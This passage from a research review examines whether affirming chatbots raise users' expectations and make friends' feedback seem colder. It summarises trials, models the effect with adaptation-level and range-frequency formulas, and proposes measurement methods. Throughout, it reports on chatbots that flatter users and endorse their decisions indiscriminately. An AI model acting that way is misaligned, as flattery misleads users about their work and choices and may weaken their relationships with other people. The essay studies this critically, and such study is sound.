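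The drop is also hard to interpret because it is a difference between two groups, and either could have changed. The neutral chatbot presented several perspectives on each problem, which may have helped people get on better with the others involved. If so, the affirming chatbot could have had no effect on its users' social lives. Comparing them with people who had no chatbot would help. The trial included such a group, but its members completed only the first and last surveys, and the main comparison for social satisfaction is between the two chatbots.

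That matters in practice because hardly anyone chooses between an affirming chatbot and a neutral one like this. The researchers had GPT-4o write the neutral replies, then removed any approval in a second step. Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often as a version told to approve of them. For most people, the realistic alternative to an affirming chatbot is talking to a friend or to nobody.

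### Other reasons for lower satisfaction

Participants spent much of the three weeks discussing conflicts, and a chatbot that always took their side could have turned them against the people involved. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in another experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, the affirming chatbot had not made participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This result makes the explanation less likely, although twelve conversations might still have that effect.

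Participants' social lives could also have actually become worse. The affirming chatbot's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user, and people with that chatbot reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. Someone who refuses to help her brother move house because a chatbot approved may well have a less pleasant lunch with him afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues think perception changed rather than behaviour, because participants spent as much time with others as before. But the amount of time people spend together doesn't show how well they get along.

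The 0.19-point drop could also be a label shift, meaning a change in how people used the scale rather than in how much they enjoyed time with friends. After three weeks of wholehearted agreement from a chatbot, people may have expected more before calling themselves "satisfied", and so rated the same evening with friends 5 instead of 6. Participants didn't avoid their friends, which would have been a sign that their feelings had changed, and the affirming chatbot's users didn't differ from the others in general emotional well-being. But a small loss of enjoyment might not have affected either of these, so it remains a possible explanation.

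If the comparison hypothesis is right, people with few friends should be affected most, because they have fewer kind remarks to compare with the chatbot's. The researchers found that the strength of participants' social networks made no difference to any of the trial's main outcomes. But those outcomes didn't include social satisfaction, so the prediction is still untested for that measure.

Even if the drop were confirmed, it would be evidence about the effect of affirmation, because the chatbots had identical instructions on tone. Their warmth may still have differed. Removing approval from the neutral replies probably also removed phrases such as "it makes sense that you were upset", and in the second experiment people found the affirming chatbot more caring. The trial therefore tests whether being agreed with changes how people see their friends, which is close to the hypothesis but not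 the same. A chatbot that said "fix section two" very warmly might have a different effect.

### Whom people turn to next

In the fifth experiment, a majority preferred the affirming chatbot. Those who chose it were more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that it was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. If affirming chatbots do lower people's satisfaction with their friends, many users will choose them.

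Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather share it with an AI chatbot or another participant. In two of their experiments, the researchers assigned each person a partner regardless of this preference. The pair exchanged messages for five minutes, and the person sharing the experience knew whether their partner was a human or an AI. The analysis included 944 people who had shared an experience.

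People rated the AI as better than a human only if they had asked for an AI. Those who had wanted a person but got an AI rated it about the same as others rated their human partners on most measures. Another AI model scored the AI's replies as equally empathic in both cases, so similar replies felt better to people who had wanted an AI. This suggests that trials that give everyone a chatbot may underestimate its effect on people who seek one out.

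Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again. But most of the difference seems to come from the human conversations. By the researchers' counts, about 68% of the people assigned to an AI and 62% of those assigned to a human had wanted an AI from the start. Talking to an AI therefore raised the share by about 2 percentage points, while talking to a stranger lowered it by about 17.

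After talking with strangers, participants thought them much less judgemental than they had expected (d = 1.02). This is encouraging because an actual conversation might correct people who, after using an affirming chatbot, expected to need more effort with a friend.

The strangers did less well at giving emotional support. People who had asked for a human and got one received less of it than they had expected (d = 0.38). They had not talked to a chatbot during the experiment, so a warm chatbot conversation minutes earlier can't explain their disappointment. Without this comparison group, it would be easy to blame a chatbot if its users felt the same disappointment.

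### A month of personal conversations

Shi and colleagues also analysed data from 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, in a trial conducted with OpenAI. The researchers had assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could say yes to both.

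| Daily conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Using ChatGPT every day changed very little by itself. The shift towards AI appeared among people who discussed personal matters or were free to. The fall in choosing a human was significantly larger among people who discussed personal topics than among those who discussed non-personal ones, but people who could discuss anything did not differ significantly from the non-personal group. This fits the earlier point that hours of use are a poor guide to what a chatbot tells a user, since someone who spends all day asking it about spreadsheets has little reason to change her mind about whom to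 confide in.

Although 2,539 people enrolled, the results come only from those who kept up a demanding routine. Most of the others missed tasks or surveys. The groups also began with different preferences, which the researchers accounted for in their main analysis.

They also looked at what was said in the conversations. People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose an AI afterwards, and those whose chatbot expressed more empathy were less likely to choose a human. Empathy from a chatbot could draw people away from each other, but the link could also arise because people who already preferred confiding in an AI would have told it more and so received more empathy. The analysis took account of the preference people stated at the start, but they gave it as a yes-or-no answer, which gives little indication of how strong it was.

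### Preferring the chatbot without thinking less of people

People's preferences can change without their neutral point changing, though the two changes can look alike. Someone who discovers a good bakery next door may stop walking to the old one but still enjoy the old one's bread as much as ever. Similarly, after five minutes with an AI, participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments found it more emotionally supportive than they had expected (d = 0.91). Those who had originally wanted a human now rated the AI's support as highly as those who preferred AI had rated it before they started.

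In adaptation-level theory, a rise in the neutral point would reduce the user's pleasure in both the chatbot's and the colleague's remarks without changing which she prefers. In the ten-remark example, the chatbot's average remark (8.6) is 3.6 points above the colleague's (5) whether the neutral point is 4 or 6.3.

So choosing an AI more often and finding friends colder can each happen without the other. To show that the neutral point had moved, Shi and colleagues would have needed to ask participants how they felt about the same supportive message from a friend before and after the 28 days. They asked only whom participants would choose, and people may act differently when they are upset and a friend is in the next room.

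A user's choice of whom to confide in could still affect her neutral point later. If she takes her troubles to a chatbot, she hears fewer comforting words from people, so the chatbot's replies make up a larger share of what she remembers. Her friends may then seem colder to her because she has stopped giving them the chance to comfort her.

### Whether a higher standard is harmful

If chatbots raise what people expect of each other, some users may be better off. A person whose partner has ignored or insulted her for years may have come to see this as normal, and might need to expect better before she leaves.

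One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said that her former boyfriend "would not listen at all". After they broke up, she turned to an AI companion, found that it listened and comforted her, and decided to look for those qualities in the next man she dated. She deleted the app about two months later. Another participant, whose former girlfriend didn't like him talking to anyone else, was confused at first when his AI companion encouraged him.

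Other accounts describe recovery from worse treatment. A woman interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of romantic relationships with chatbots, had modelled her AI partner on a violent former boyfriend. She gradually reshaped it into what she called a "guiding partner", and said its understanding had made her calmer with people who complained at work.

Shekhar and Mabaso (2026), in *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, studied 8,757 YouTube comments on a news programme about AI companions and closely analysed 527 comments from the most popular threads. Many people who defended AI companions compared them with past abuse or neglect rather than with a good relationship. One wrote of liking AI because "it does not mentally abuse me the way my ex-partner did". The comments all come from a single video, and nobody can check the commenters' stories. Many commenters also describe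 using AI to avoid people who might hurt them, which may protect them but isn't the same as finding kinder people.

The argument against holding friends and family to a higher standard is that good relationships are often uncomfortable. Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, made this argument in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in *Science* published alongside the research by Cheng and colleagues. Asking real people for advice exposes us to their disagreement and disapproval. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she told Scientific American. She thinks distorted feedback from chatbots makes people less able to navigate the real social world.

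Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), in *Against frictionless AI*, extend this argument to loneliness. They compare it to hunger or pain because loneliness is an unpleasant signal that prompts people to act, for example by calling an old friend or accepting an invitation they would normally decline. A chatbot that soothes loneliness may remove the motivation to do so. They also think that disagreement and compromise make friendships deeper, much as effort makes people value their work. The research they cite on the value of effort mostly concerns tasks such as writing, so they apply it to friendship by analogy.

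They accept that friction helps only up to a point. Moderate effort seems to make an activity more meaningful, but too much overwhelms people. They would not withhold AI companions from an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends, who has less use for corrective feedback than a teenager still learning to make friends.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly talking about different standards. Someone who leaves a man who never listens is expecting more kindness, while Perry worries about people who come to expect agreement. A good friend can listen sympathetically and then say that the angry email was a mistake, and a user can want that sympathy without resenting the criticism. An affirming chatbot makes this harder to learn because it offers sympathy and agreement together, so the user may come to think that kind people are those who agree with her.

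The same person can come to want both more comfort and more obedience from a partner. One man in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said his AI companion had helped him see that he wanted a partner who could comfort him, which his mother had never known how to do. Because the companion accepted him unconditionally, he also wished for a partner who was "a little more obedient", though he knew this wasn't realistic.

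A chatbot can also offer things no friend can, such as answering at once at three in the morning and never needing comfort in return. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that if AI could offer healthier relationships than people can, that would itself be a risk, because it could damage relationships between humans. Chinese women with an AI boyfriend on the app Soul, interviewed for *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), said its constant attention had set a standard that men they met offline could hardly reach. In *If I Can See You* (2026), a study of how people imagine AI companions with visible bodies, one participant thought that getting used to a companion that always responded perfectly could make real people harder to engage with.

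A higher standard does the most harm when nobody can meet it. The user can ask her colleague to say what he liked about a draft before he lists its faults, and he can probably do that. But if she wants him to be delighted by every draft, she will be disappointed, or he will start lying to her.

Having an AI companion doesn't always raise someone's expectations of other people. Another woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* felt so fulfilled by hers that she thought she could now accept whatever marriage her family arranged, "even if it is a marriage without love". She expected less of a husband because she no longer needed affection from him. A third participant ended her AI romance because it lacked the depth of spending time with someone in person. A woman who kept both kinds of relationship said this gave her a clearer idea of what people can realistically do.

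The average drop in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found could include any mixture of these cases. A user would report being less satisfied with their social interactions whether they had stopped putting up with a cruel brother or stopped enjoying a kind one.

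## What the theories predict for heavy users

Participants in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues had about a dozen conversations with a chatbot and otherwise lived as usual. Heavy users get much more of their praise, criticism and comfort from chatbots, so if chatbots change what feels ordinary, the change should be clearest in them. The theories of the neutral point predict roughly how large the change would be. Nobody has tested these predictions directly, and research on heavy users has mostly measured loneliness and time spent with others.

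### The chatbot's share of the feedback

Let p be the share of a user's feedback that comes from a chatbot, A the average warmth of that feedback, and H the average warmth of what people tell her. If her neutral point is the mean of everything she hears, as in adaptation-level theory, the chatbot raises it by

shift = p(A − H)

In the ten-remark example, H was 4 and A was 8.6. The shift is 0.46 points if a tenth of her feedback comes from the chatbot, and 2.3 points if half does. The colleague's "good, but fix section two", which is a 5, falls below neutral once the shift exceeds 1.

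She may give less weight to praise from a machine. If each chatbot remark counts k times as much as a remark from a person, the chatbot's effective share is

s = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

and the shift is s(A − H). Suppose half her feedback comes from the chatbot but she gives it only a quarter of the usual weight. Then s is 0.2 and the shift is 0.92, which leaves the colleague's remark just above neutral.

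Discounting the chatbot's praise helps light users proportionally more than heavy ones. With k = 0.25, the shift at p = 0.1 falls by nearly three quarters, from 0.46 to 0.12. At p = 0.9 it falls by less than a quarter, from 4.1 to 3.2, because the user hears too little from people to outweigh even heavily discounted praise. Knowing that a chatbot flatters everyone therefore least protects those who rarely hear from anyone else.

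### Why hours are a poor measure

A user's hours with a chatbot don't show what she talks about, and chatbot praise varies a lot by topic. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of over a million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Her hours also don't show how much feedback she gets from people, which affects the chatbot's share of the feedback she receives.

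Here are three invented users, with the number of evaluative or comforting remarks each hears in a week:

| User | Hours with chatbot | Remarks from chatbot | Remarks from people | p | Shift, full weight | Shift, k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer in a busy office | 30 | 5 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Office worker asking about her divorce | 4 | 15 | 15 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.92 |
| Freelancer who works from home and lives alone | 6 | 12 | 4 | 0.75 | 3.45 | 1.97 |

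The programmer spends by far the most time with the chatbot but has the smallest shift. Even that shift is probably an overestimate, since chatbots seem to praise code less strongly than personal decisions. The freelancer is the only one for whom the colleague's remark would fall below neutral even with the discount. If she heard two remarks from people instead of four, her p would rise to 0.86 even if she sent the chatbot no extra messages.

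Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI for two weeks, and the results offer some support for looking beyond hours of use. Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but how long participants used AI each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had become more embedded in the routines of the longer-term users. The slow accumulation of memories could also make years of use matter more than daily hours, but the trial didn't measure how much feedback anyone got from ChatGPT.

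Isolated people, remote workers and people who seek personal advice are the most likely to have a high p. Remote workers don't hear the passing comments that colleagues make in an office, and people who seek advice ask about the topics on which chatbots are most approving. One person can have several of these traits. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being.

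A high p may also come from having less human contact and using chatbots more at the same time. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent somewhat less time with people in person. But the researchers asked about time with people only in that survey, so they can't tell which changed first. They also lost 63% of the original 1,182 participants, mostly because these people had left the recruitment platform.

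A single number may not be enough to describe each user's chatbot use. The office worker could get 90% of her comfort and 10% of the comments on her work from a chatbot. If she keeps separate comparison sets for the two, her sister's sympathy should seem colder to her long before her colleague's comments do.

### Giving up the chatbot

If memory fades, the shift should shrink after she stops. In the updating formula from Frederick and Loewenstein, each new remark moves the neutral point a fraction a of the way towards itself. After m ordinary remarks from people,

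remaining shift = original shift × (1 − a)^m

With a = 0.01, the shift halves about every 69 remarks. A user who starts with a shift of 2.3 needs 83 remarks before the colleague's 5 is back above neutral. That takes a little over a week if she hears ten a day, but nearly twelve weeks if she hears one. The freelancer would recover slowly because she hears few remarks from other people, which is also why her shift was large.

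The formula also implies that if she gives up the chatbot and sees nobody, her neutral point will stay where it is, because no new remarks arrive to lower it. Under habituation, by contrast, a weakened response can recover with rest alone. She might enjoy the chatbot's praise again after a week alone, but she would still find her colleague cold if her neutral point had risen.

Recovery could remain incomplete under range-frequency theory, which also takes account of the extremes. Suppose people's remarks are spread evenly over 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If she remembers many of them, and range and rank have equal weight, she judges the colleague's 5 at about 0.73 on the scale from 0 to 1. As long as she also remembers one chatbot compliment of 9, her judgement can't rise above about 0.56, however many ordinary remarks follow. It would recover fully only when she forgot that compliment or stopped counting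 it.

### Where the theories disagree

The table compares five accounts' predictions of how people's remarks will seem to a user. "Rank only" is the original form of decision by sampling. The assimilation row is based on the assumption that the chatbot's tone colours how the user hears people.

| Account | More of her feedback comes from the chatbot | One extreme compliment | The chatbot sometimes criticises | She stops using it | Which human remarks change most |
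|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation level | People seem colder, in proportion to its share | Tiny effect if she remembers many remarks | All human remarks recover equally | Steady recovery as people speak to her | All equally |
| Range-frequency | People seem colder, with a large early drop | Large effect | The coldest remarks recover most | Partial recovery until she forgets the extremes | The warmest |
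| Rank only | People seem colder, in proportion to its share | Counts like any remark that beats people's | All human remarks recover equally | Steady recovery as people speak to her | The warmest |
| Assimilation | People seem warmer | People may briefly seem warmer | People seem harsher | People seem less warm again | The ambiguous ones |
| Separate scales | No change | No change | No change | No change | None |

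The theories make clearly different predictions about the effect of a single extreme compliment. For a user who remembers 1,000 ordinary remarks, adding a 9 raises the mean by only 0.005 and hardly changes any ranks. But it widens the range from 2–6 to 2–9, which under range-frequency theory lowers her judgment of the colleague's 5 from 0.73 to 0.56. After that, each additional tenth of her feedback that comes from the chatbot lowers that judgment by only about 0.035, provided the chatbot's remarks rank above people's and never exceed 9. The initial drop would be smaller or absent for someone whose range already included lavish praise from people or novels.

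If range-frequency theory is right, comparing heavy users with light ones would miss more than half of the effect. The judgement falls by 0.34 between no chatbot and p = 0.5, but by only 0.14 between p = 0.1 and p = 0.5, because light users would already have heard the compliment that causes most of the fall. If adaptation-level theory is right, the same comparison would capture four fifths of the effect.

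An occasional harsh remark from the chatbot could make the colleague's remark seem warmer. If one of the chatbot's five remarks in the ten-remark example were a 1 instead of a 9, the mean would fall from 6.3 to 5.5, and the colleague's 5 would be 0.5 below neutral instead of 1.3. The range-frequency judgement of that 5 would rise from 0.38 to 0.47. The coldest remark from a person, a 2, would no longer be the coldest the user had heard, and its judgement would rise from 0 to 0.12. A chatbot that is frank about weak drafts may therefore improve her view of other people more than one that merely praises a little less.

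Some evidence suggests that rank affects how people judge help, as well as salaries and squares. Wood, Brown and Maltby (2011), in *Thanks, but I'm Used to Better*, had people imagine eleven friends who each lent them a different sum of money or spent a different amount of time helping them. People felt quite different amounts of gratitude for the same £36 loan, or the same 49 minutes of help, depending on how it ranked among what the other friends gave. This fits both range-frequency theory and the rank-only account. But all the help came from imagined friends, so the study doesn't show whether people would rank a chatbot's help alongside help from friends.

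Both theories predict that the kindest human remarks lose the most appeal. The gambling experiments by Voichek and Novemsky suggest that heavy users might instead enjoy compliments from people as much as ever but take criticism worse. Rank and range alone wouldn't explain that pattern.

### The people who use ChatGPT most

Researchers have not asked heavy users and comparable light users to judge the same remark from the same person, so we don't know where a heavy user's neutral point lies. Existing research is more useful for learning who gets emotional feedback from chatbots and how their social lives change.

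Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotion in over 3 million conversations. They focused on "power users", people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never showed most of the signs, such as seeking support or expressing affection. Only the top tenth of users for each sign showed it regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations.

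So even among people chosen for their heavy use, emotional conversation was concentrated in a small group. Average results for all users could easily hide a large effect on that group. But the classifiers don't measure p. They would probably fail to flag a power user whose business plans ChatGPT kept calling brilliant, and they don't measure what her friends tell her.

Over the months that Phang and colleagues followed the power users, signs of emotion stayed flat or fell for most of them and increased for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives was responsible.

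The researchers also surveyed power users and randomly selected voice users, and received 4,076 responses. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, though only a minority in either group did. They also expected to be slightly more upset if its voice or personality changed. The survey appeared as a pop-up that people could ignore, so those with strong feelings about ChatGPT may be overrepresented.

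### A month with ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues also report the 28-day trial that Shi and colleagues later used to study whom people would choose to confide in. On average, the 981 people who completed it were less lonely at the end but socialised less. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less than those who spent less time with it. The 10% of participants who spent the most time with it also became more emotionally dependent on it.

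The averages are hard to interpret because everybody in the trial used ChatGPT. Without a group that didn't, there is no way to know whether people would have become less lonely that month anyway.

The results for time spent have a different problem, which is that participants decided for themselves how long to talk beyond the required five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and the topic. Lonelier participants also showed more emotion in their conversations from the start. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the beginning of the trial, which helps, but this can't account for later events. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might then have both talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier. "Heavy" use is also relative here, since even the most active participant averaged less than half an hour a day.

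The trial gave some participants a voice mode instructed to be engaging, others a voice mode instructed to be professional and emotionally distant, and the rest text. Text replies contained more emotional cues than even the engaging voice, so text users had a warm chatbot and distant-voice users had a cool one. If contrast with a warm chatbot kept people from socialising, long use of the distant voice should have done the least harm. But people who used it for a long time socialised less than comparable text users. This is only weak evidence against the contrast hypothesis, because participants chose how long to talk and speech differs from text in much more than warmth.

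Participants assigned personal topics ended up lonelier than those free to discuss anything, after the researchers adjusted for time spent, but less dependent on the chatbot. Because topics were randomly assigned, this comparison is more informative about the kind of feedback people get than the results for time spent. Adjusting for time partly removes that advantage, because the topic may have affected how long people wanted to talk. The difference in loneliness also disappeared among people who used the chatbot for longer, though one would expect it to be larger among them if a growing share of personal feedback from ChatGPT had caused it.

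### Loneliness before and after

Surveys that follow people over time can at least show whether social chatbot use or loneliness tends to come first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. According to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), participants answered up to four surveys about how often they had used chatbots socially, such as for life advice or company, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use in each survey.

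People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use had increased also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. The share model would predict this pattern if both steps were causal. In the model, isolation reduces the feedback a user gets from people and leads her to a chatbot, and both changes raise p. The remarks she still hears from people then seem colder and leave her feeling more alone.

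The second half of that loop, from chatbot use to loneliness, depends on how one measures loneliness. Folk and Dunn found it with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but more chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. Perhaps users can start to feel isolated while their friendships stay the same, which would fit the contrast hypothesis. The result could also be due to chance, since a single question is a noisy measure, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

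The researchers accounted for major events such as breakups and moves, but smaller troubles, such as a friend who slowly stops calling, could still drive both chatbot use and isolation. A user might turn to a chatbot first and only later admit to herself that she is lonely, so the order of her answers would wrongly suggest that the chatbot use led to the loneliness.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* avoids this problem by randomly assigning 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which included how pleased people were with the things they did with others. But only 155 people finished. A study that small would miss a true effect of d = 0.20 about three times in four, and that is the size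 of the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

After one and two weeks, the Replika group wanted company, support or someone to talk to more than the word-game group did (1.95 compared with 1.46 after the first week, on a 1-to-5 scale). The difference was no longer significant by the end of the trial. This is some evidence against the worry that a companion chatbot removes the motivation to seek people out, although the questions didn't specify human company.

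The trial also offers some evidence on whether contrast is strongest when the chatbot seems most like a person. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships, and they mostly thought the effect was good. This seems to contradict the contrast hypothesis, but people who attributed more of a mind to the word games also reported a larger effect, so some participants may have given higher ratings to everything. People's own accounts of how a chatbot affected them are also a poor guide to whether a friend's kindness still pleases them as much.

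Because lonely people choose to use chatbots more, another way to test the effect of chatbots is to take them away from people who already use them. If using AI had raised participants' neutral point, two weeks without it should have made other people seem warmer. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, satisfaction with social interactions rose by 0.14 standard deviations more among people who stopped for two weeks than among those who stopped for a day, just short of statistical significance (p-value = 0.053). The two-week group also saw more of other people in person, which could have made them more satisfied without changing what they considered warm.

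People who had taken a break from AI were also still less lonely than the comparison group two weeks after they could use it again. If their neutral point had fallen during the break, it should have started to rise once they resumed hearing the chatbot's remarks. Participants reported using AI less than before, which might have slowed the rise, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference in use between the groups. New habits, such as asking a colleague for ideas instead of ChatGPT, explain the lasting benefit more easily.

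## How a shift could be measured

No published study seems to have varied a chatbot's emotional intensity and then measured how its users judge messages from people, though some come close. Ibrahim and colleagues varied affirmation but kept the instructions on tone the same. Kirk and colleagues varied warmth, but their participants rated only the chatbot. Participants in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) felt more empathy for a chatbot that expressed more emotion, but this was also a reaction to the chatbot. Kim and McGill showed people videos of robots dancing or doing parkour, to make the robots seem more or less emotionally capable. According to PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, they then measured whether participants saw people as cold and mechanical. Someone could hold that view of people in general and still enjoy a text from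 a friend.

### Finding the neutral point

The quantity to measure is N, the intensity of a human message that a person finds exactly neutral. Few people could name their own N. But researchers can show someone messages of known intensity, ask whether each one sounds warm or cold, and see where her answers change over. A standard curve for this is

P(warm) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − N)))

where x is the message's intensity and k is how sharply her answers change around N. When x equals N, she is equally likely to say either. A computer finds the values of N and k that best fit her answers.

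Suppose k is 1.5 and the user's neutral point, N, starts at 4. The colleague's remark, "good, but fix section two", scores 5, so she would call it warm about 82% of the time. If N rose to 5, she would call it warm half the time, and if it rose to 6.3, as in the ten-remark example, only 12% of the time. The shift is N after using the chatbot minus N before.

People outside the trial first have to grade the messages. In best-worst scaling, a grader sees four messages at a time and picks the warmest and the coldest. Those two picks give the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. A message's score is the number of times graders picked it as warmest, minus the number of times they picked it as coldest, divided by the number of times they saw it. Vennemeyer and colleagues used this method to grade the intensity of praise, and their two annotators agreed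 well (a weighted kappa of 0.75).

Best-worst scaling is good for building the set of messages but can't detect a shift in the neutral point. If every message started to sound colder to the user by the same amount, she would still pick the same ones as warmest and coldest.

The choice of messages affects how precisely researchers can estimate N. For the user above, 36 messages spread evenly from 0 to 8 would give a standard error of about 0.41, compared with about 0.26 for 36 messages at 3, 4 and 5. Everyone should see the same messages before and after, because people judge an item partly by the others in its set. A program therefore shouldn't choose each message based on a person's previous answers, even though doing so could help it find her neutral point.

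The test could also undo some of the shift it is meant to measure. If each ordinary message moves the neutral point 1% of the way back, 36 of them would erase about 30% of the shift. Spreading the messages over several days would help, and so would comparing the groups on their first few answers.

### Telling feelings from words

"Warm" and "cold" are words, so a higher N could still reflect a change in how people use them. Several other tools can help, though each has a weakness.

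One method is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an invented person whom participants rate on the same scale as themselves. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in parts of China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Mexicans, who had recently voted out their ruling party, reported having less say than the Chinese. Participants also rated five invented people, including Moses, who lacks clean water, can't vote and "suffers in silence". Of the Chinese participants, 40% rated their own say below his. When King and colleagues compared participants' self-ratings with their ratings of the vignettes, the Mexicans ranked above the Chinese.

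With two vignettes, a simple version of the correction is

corrected rating = (own rating − lower vignette) / (higher vignette − lower vignette)

Suppose the user rates how pleased she is with the colleague's remark. She does the same for Maya, who is pleased enough with a remark to mention it at dinner, and for Tom, who is so pleased with one that he can't concentrate for an hour. At first she gives herself 5, Maya 4 and Tom 6. Her rating is halfway between theirs, so her corrected rating is 0.5. After two months with a chatbot, she gives herself 4. If she now gives Maya 3 and Tom 5, her corrected rating is still 0.5 and only her use of the scale has changed. If she still gives Maya 4 and Tom 6, her corrected rating has fallen to 0 and the remark pleases her less.

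These vignettes have to describe feelings. If they quoted the remarks that Maya and Tom received, a user whose neutral point had risen would rate those lower too, and the correction would remove the effect researchers are looking for.

The method assumes that people rate themselves and the invented characters by the same standard, and that everyone understands a vignette as showing the same level. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) tested both assumptions in health surveys of more than 52,000 people in ten countries. The first held fairly well, but the second often failed, both between countries and between social classes. Random assignment would make the groups in a chatbot trial similar at the start, but months of effusive replies could still change how people picture Maya. The problem would be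 worse in a simple comparison of heavy and light users, who might already differ at the start.

Another tool changes what people compare the remark with. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Pain With a Flash*, a child with a skinned knee and a patient in great pain from fibromyalgia, a chronic condition, might both rate their pain as 7. If they were asked to rate it against a bright light, the patient might stay at 7 while the child drops to 3. Linda Bartoshuk, who studies taste, and her colleagues built this idea into a scale by labelling its top "strongest imaginable sensation of any kind". In *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales*, they had 100 people rate tastes and tones on it, with results similar to those from an older method that compares tastes with sounds.

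*Testing Links of Food-Related Olfactory Perception to Peripheral Ghrelin and Leptin Concentrations* used a version of the scale for pleasure, which runs from −100 (the strongest imaginable dislike) to 100 (the strongest imaginable liking). The user could rate both the colleague's remark and something no chatbot affects, such as a cold drink on a hot day. If her rating of the remark fell from 15 to 8 while the drink stayed at 30, a general tendency to give lower ratings would not explain the change.

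Researchers can also correct for how generously each person uses the scale. In *A Comparison of Psychophysical Dose-Response Behaviour across 16 Sweeteners*, participants rated how heavy some bottles felt and how sweet some drinks tasted. Those who rated the bottles heavier also tended to rate the drinks sweeter (a correlation of 0.47), although the two are unrelated. The researchers therefore multiplied each person's sweetness ratings by the group's average heaviness rating and divided by that person's own.

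But a chatbot might change how a user rates praise without changing how she rates bottles and cold drinks. Both methods would then show a change in feeling when only her use of the labels had shifted. Small shifts may also be hard to detect. "Weak" is at 6 on the 100-point scale and "moderate" is at 17, so ratings of everyday remarks probably bunch near the bottom, and many people mark only the labelled points.

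In magnitude estimation, people rate how warm a remark is by giving it a number relative to a standard, such as another remark set at 100. Birnbaum (1980) found, using data from nine experiments, that people seem to compare two things by subtraction even when asked for a ratio, so we can't assume that a remark rated 200 feels twice as warm. If both remarks come to sound colder by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same, and the rating won't show the shift. The standard therefore has to be something other than a remark, such as the loudness of a tone.

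Choices between two remarks have the same limitation, since they show only which one she prefers. Choices between a remark and money are more useful. In their preliminary study, Kirk and colleagues asked people what they would pay, up to £30, for a month's access to a chatbot. Researchers could offer the user a small sum or another message from a friend, and find the sum at which she chooses each equally often. A lower sum after two months would suggest that she values the message less, but it might also mean that she has had enough praise for one day. Some people will also refuse to put a price on a friend's message.

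Finally, researchers can observe whether she replies to the colleague, how much she revises her draft, and whether she asks him to read the next one. Bernays and colleagues had participants write an email to a subordinate, and a trial could use her reply to the colleague in the same way. If she revises heavily, she may be hurt, or she may have read "good" as the chatbot would have meant it and concluded that the draft is weak. She has less reason to misread the colleague if he also gives the draft 8 out of 10, so if she still avoids him next time, that is better evidence that her feelings have changed.

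### A trial that varies only emotional intensity

Researchers could randomly assign people to a very warm chatbot, a moderately warm one, a plain one or none. Those with a chatbot would bring it short drafts and personal problems five days a week for eight weeks.

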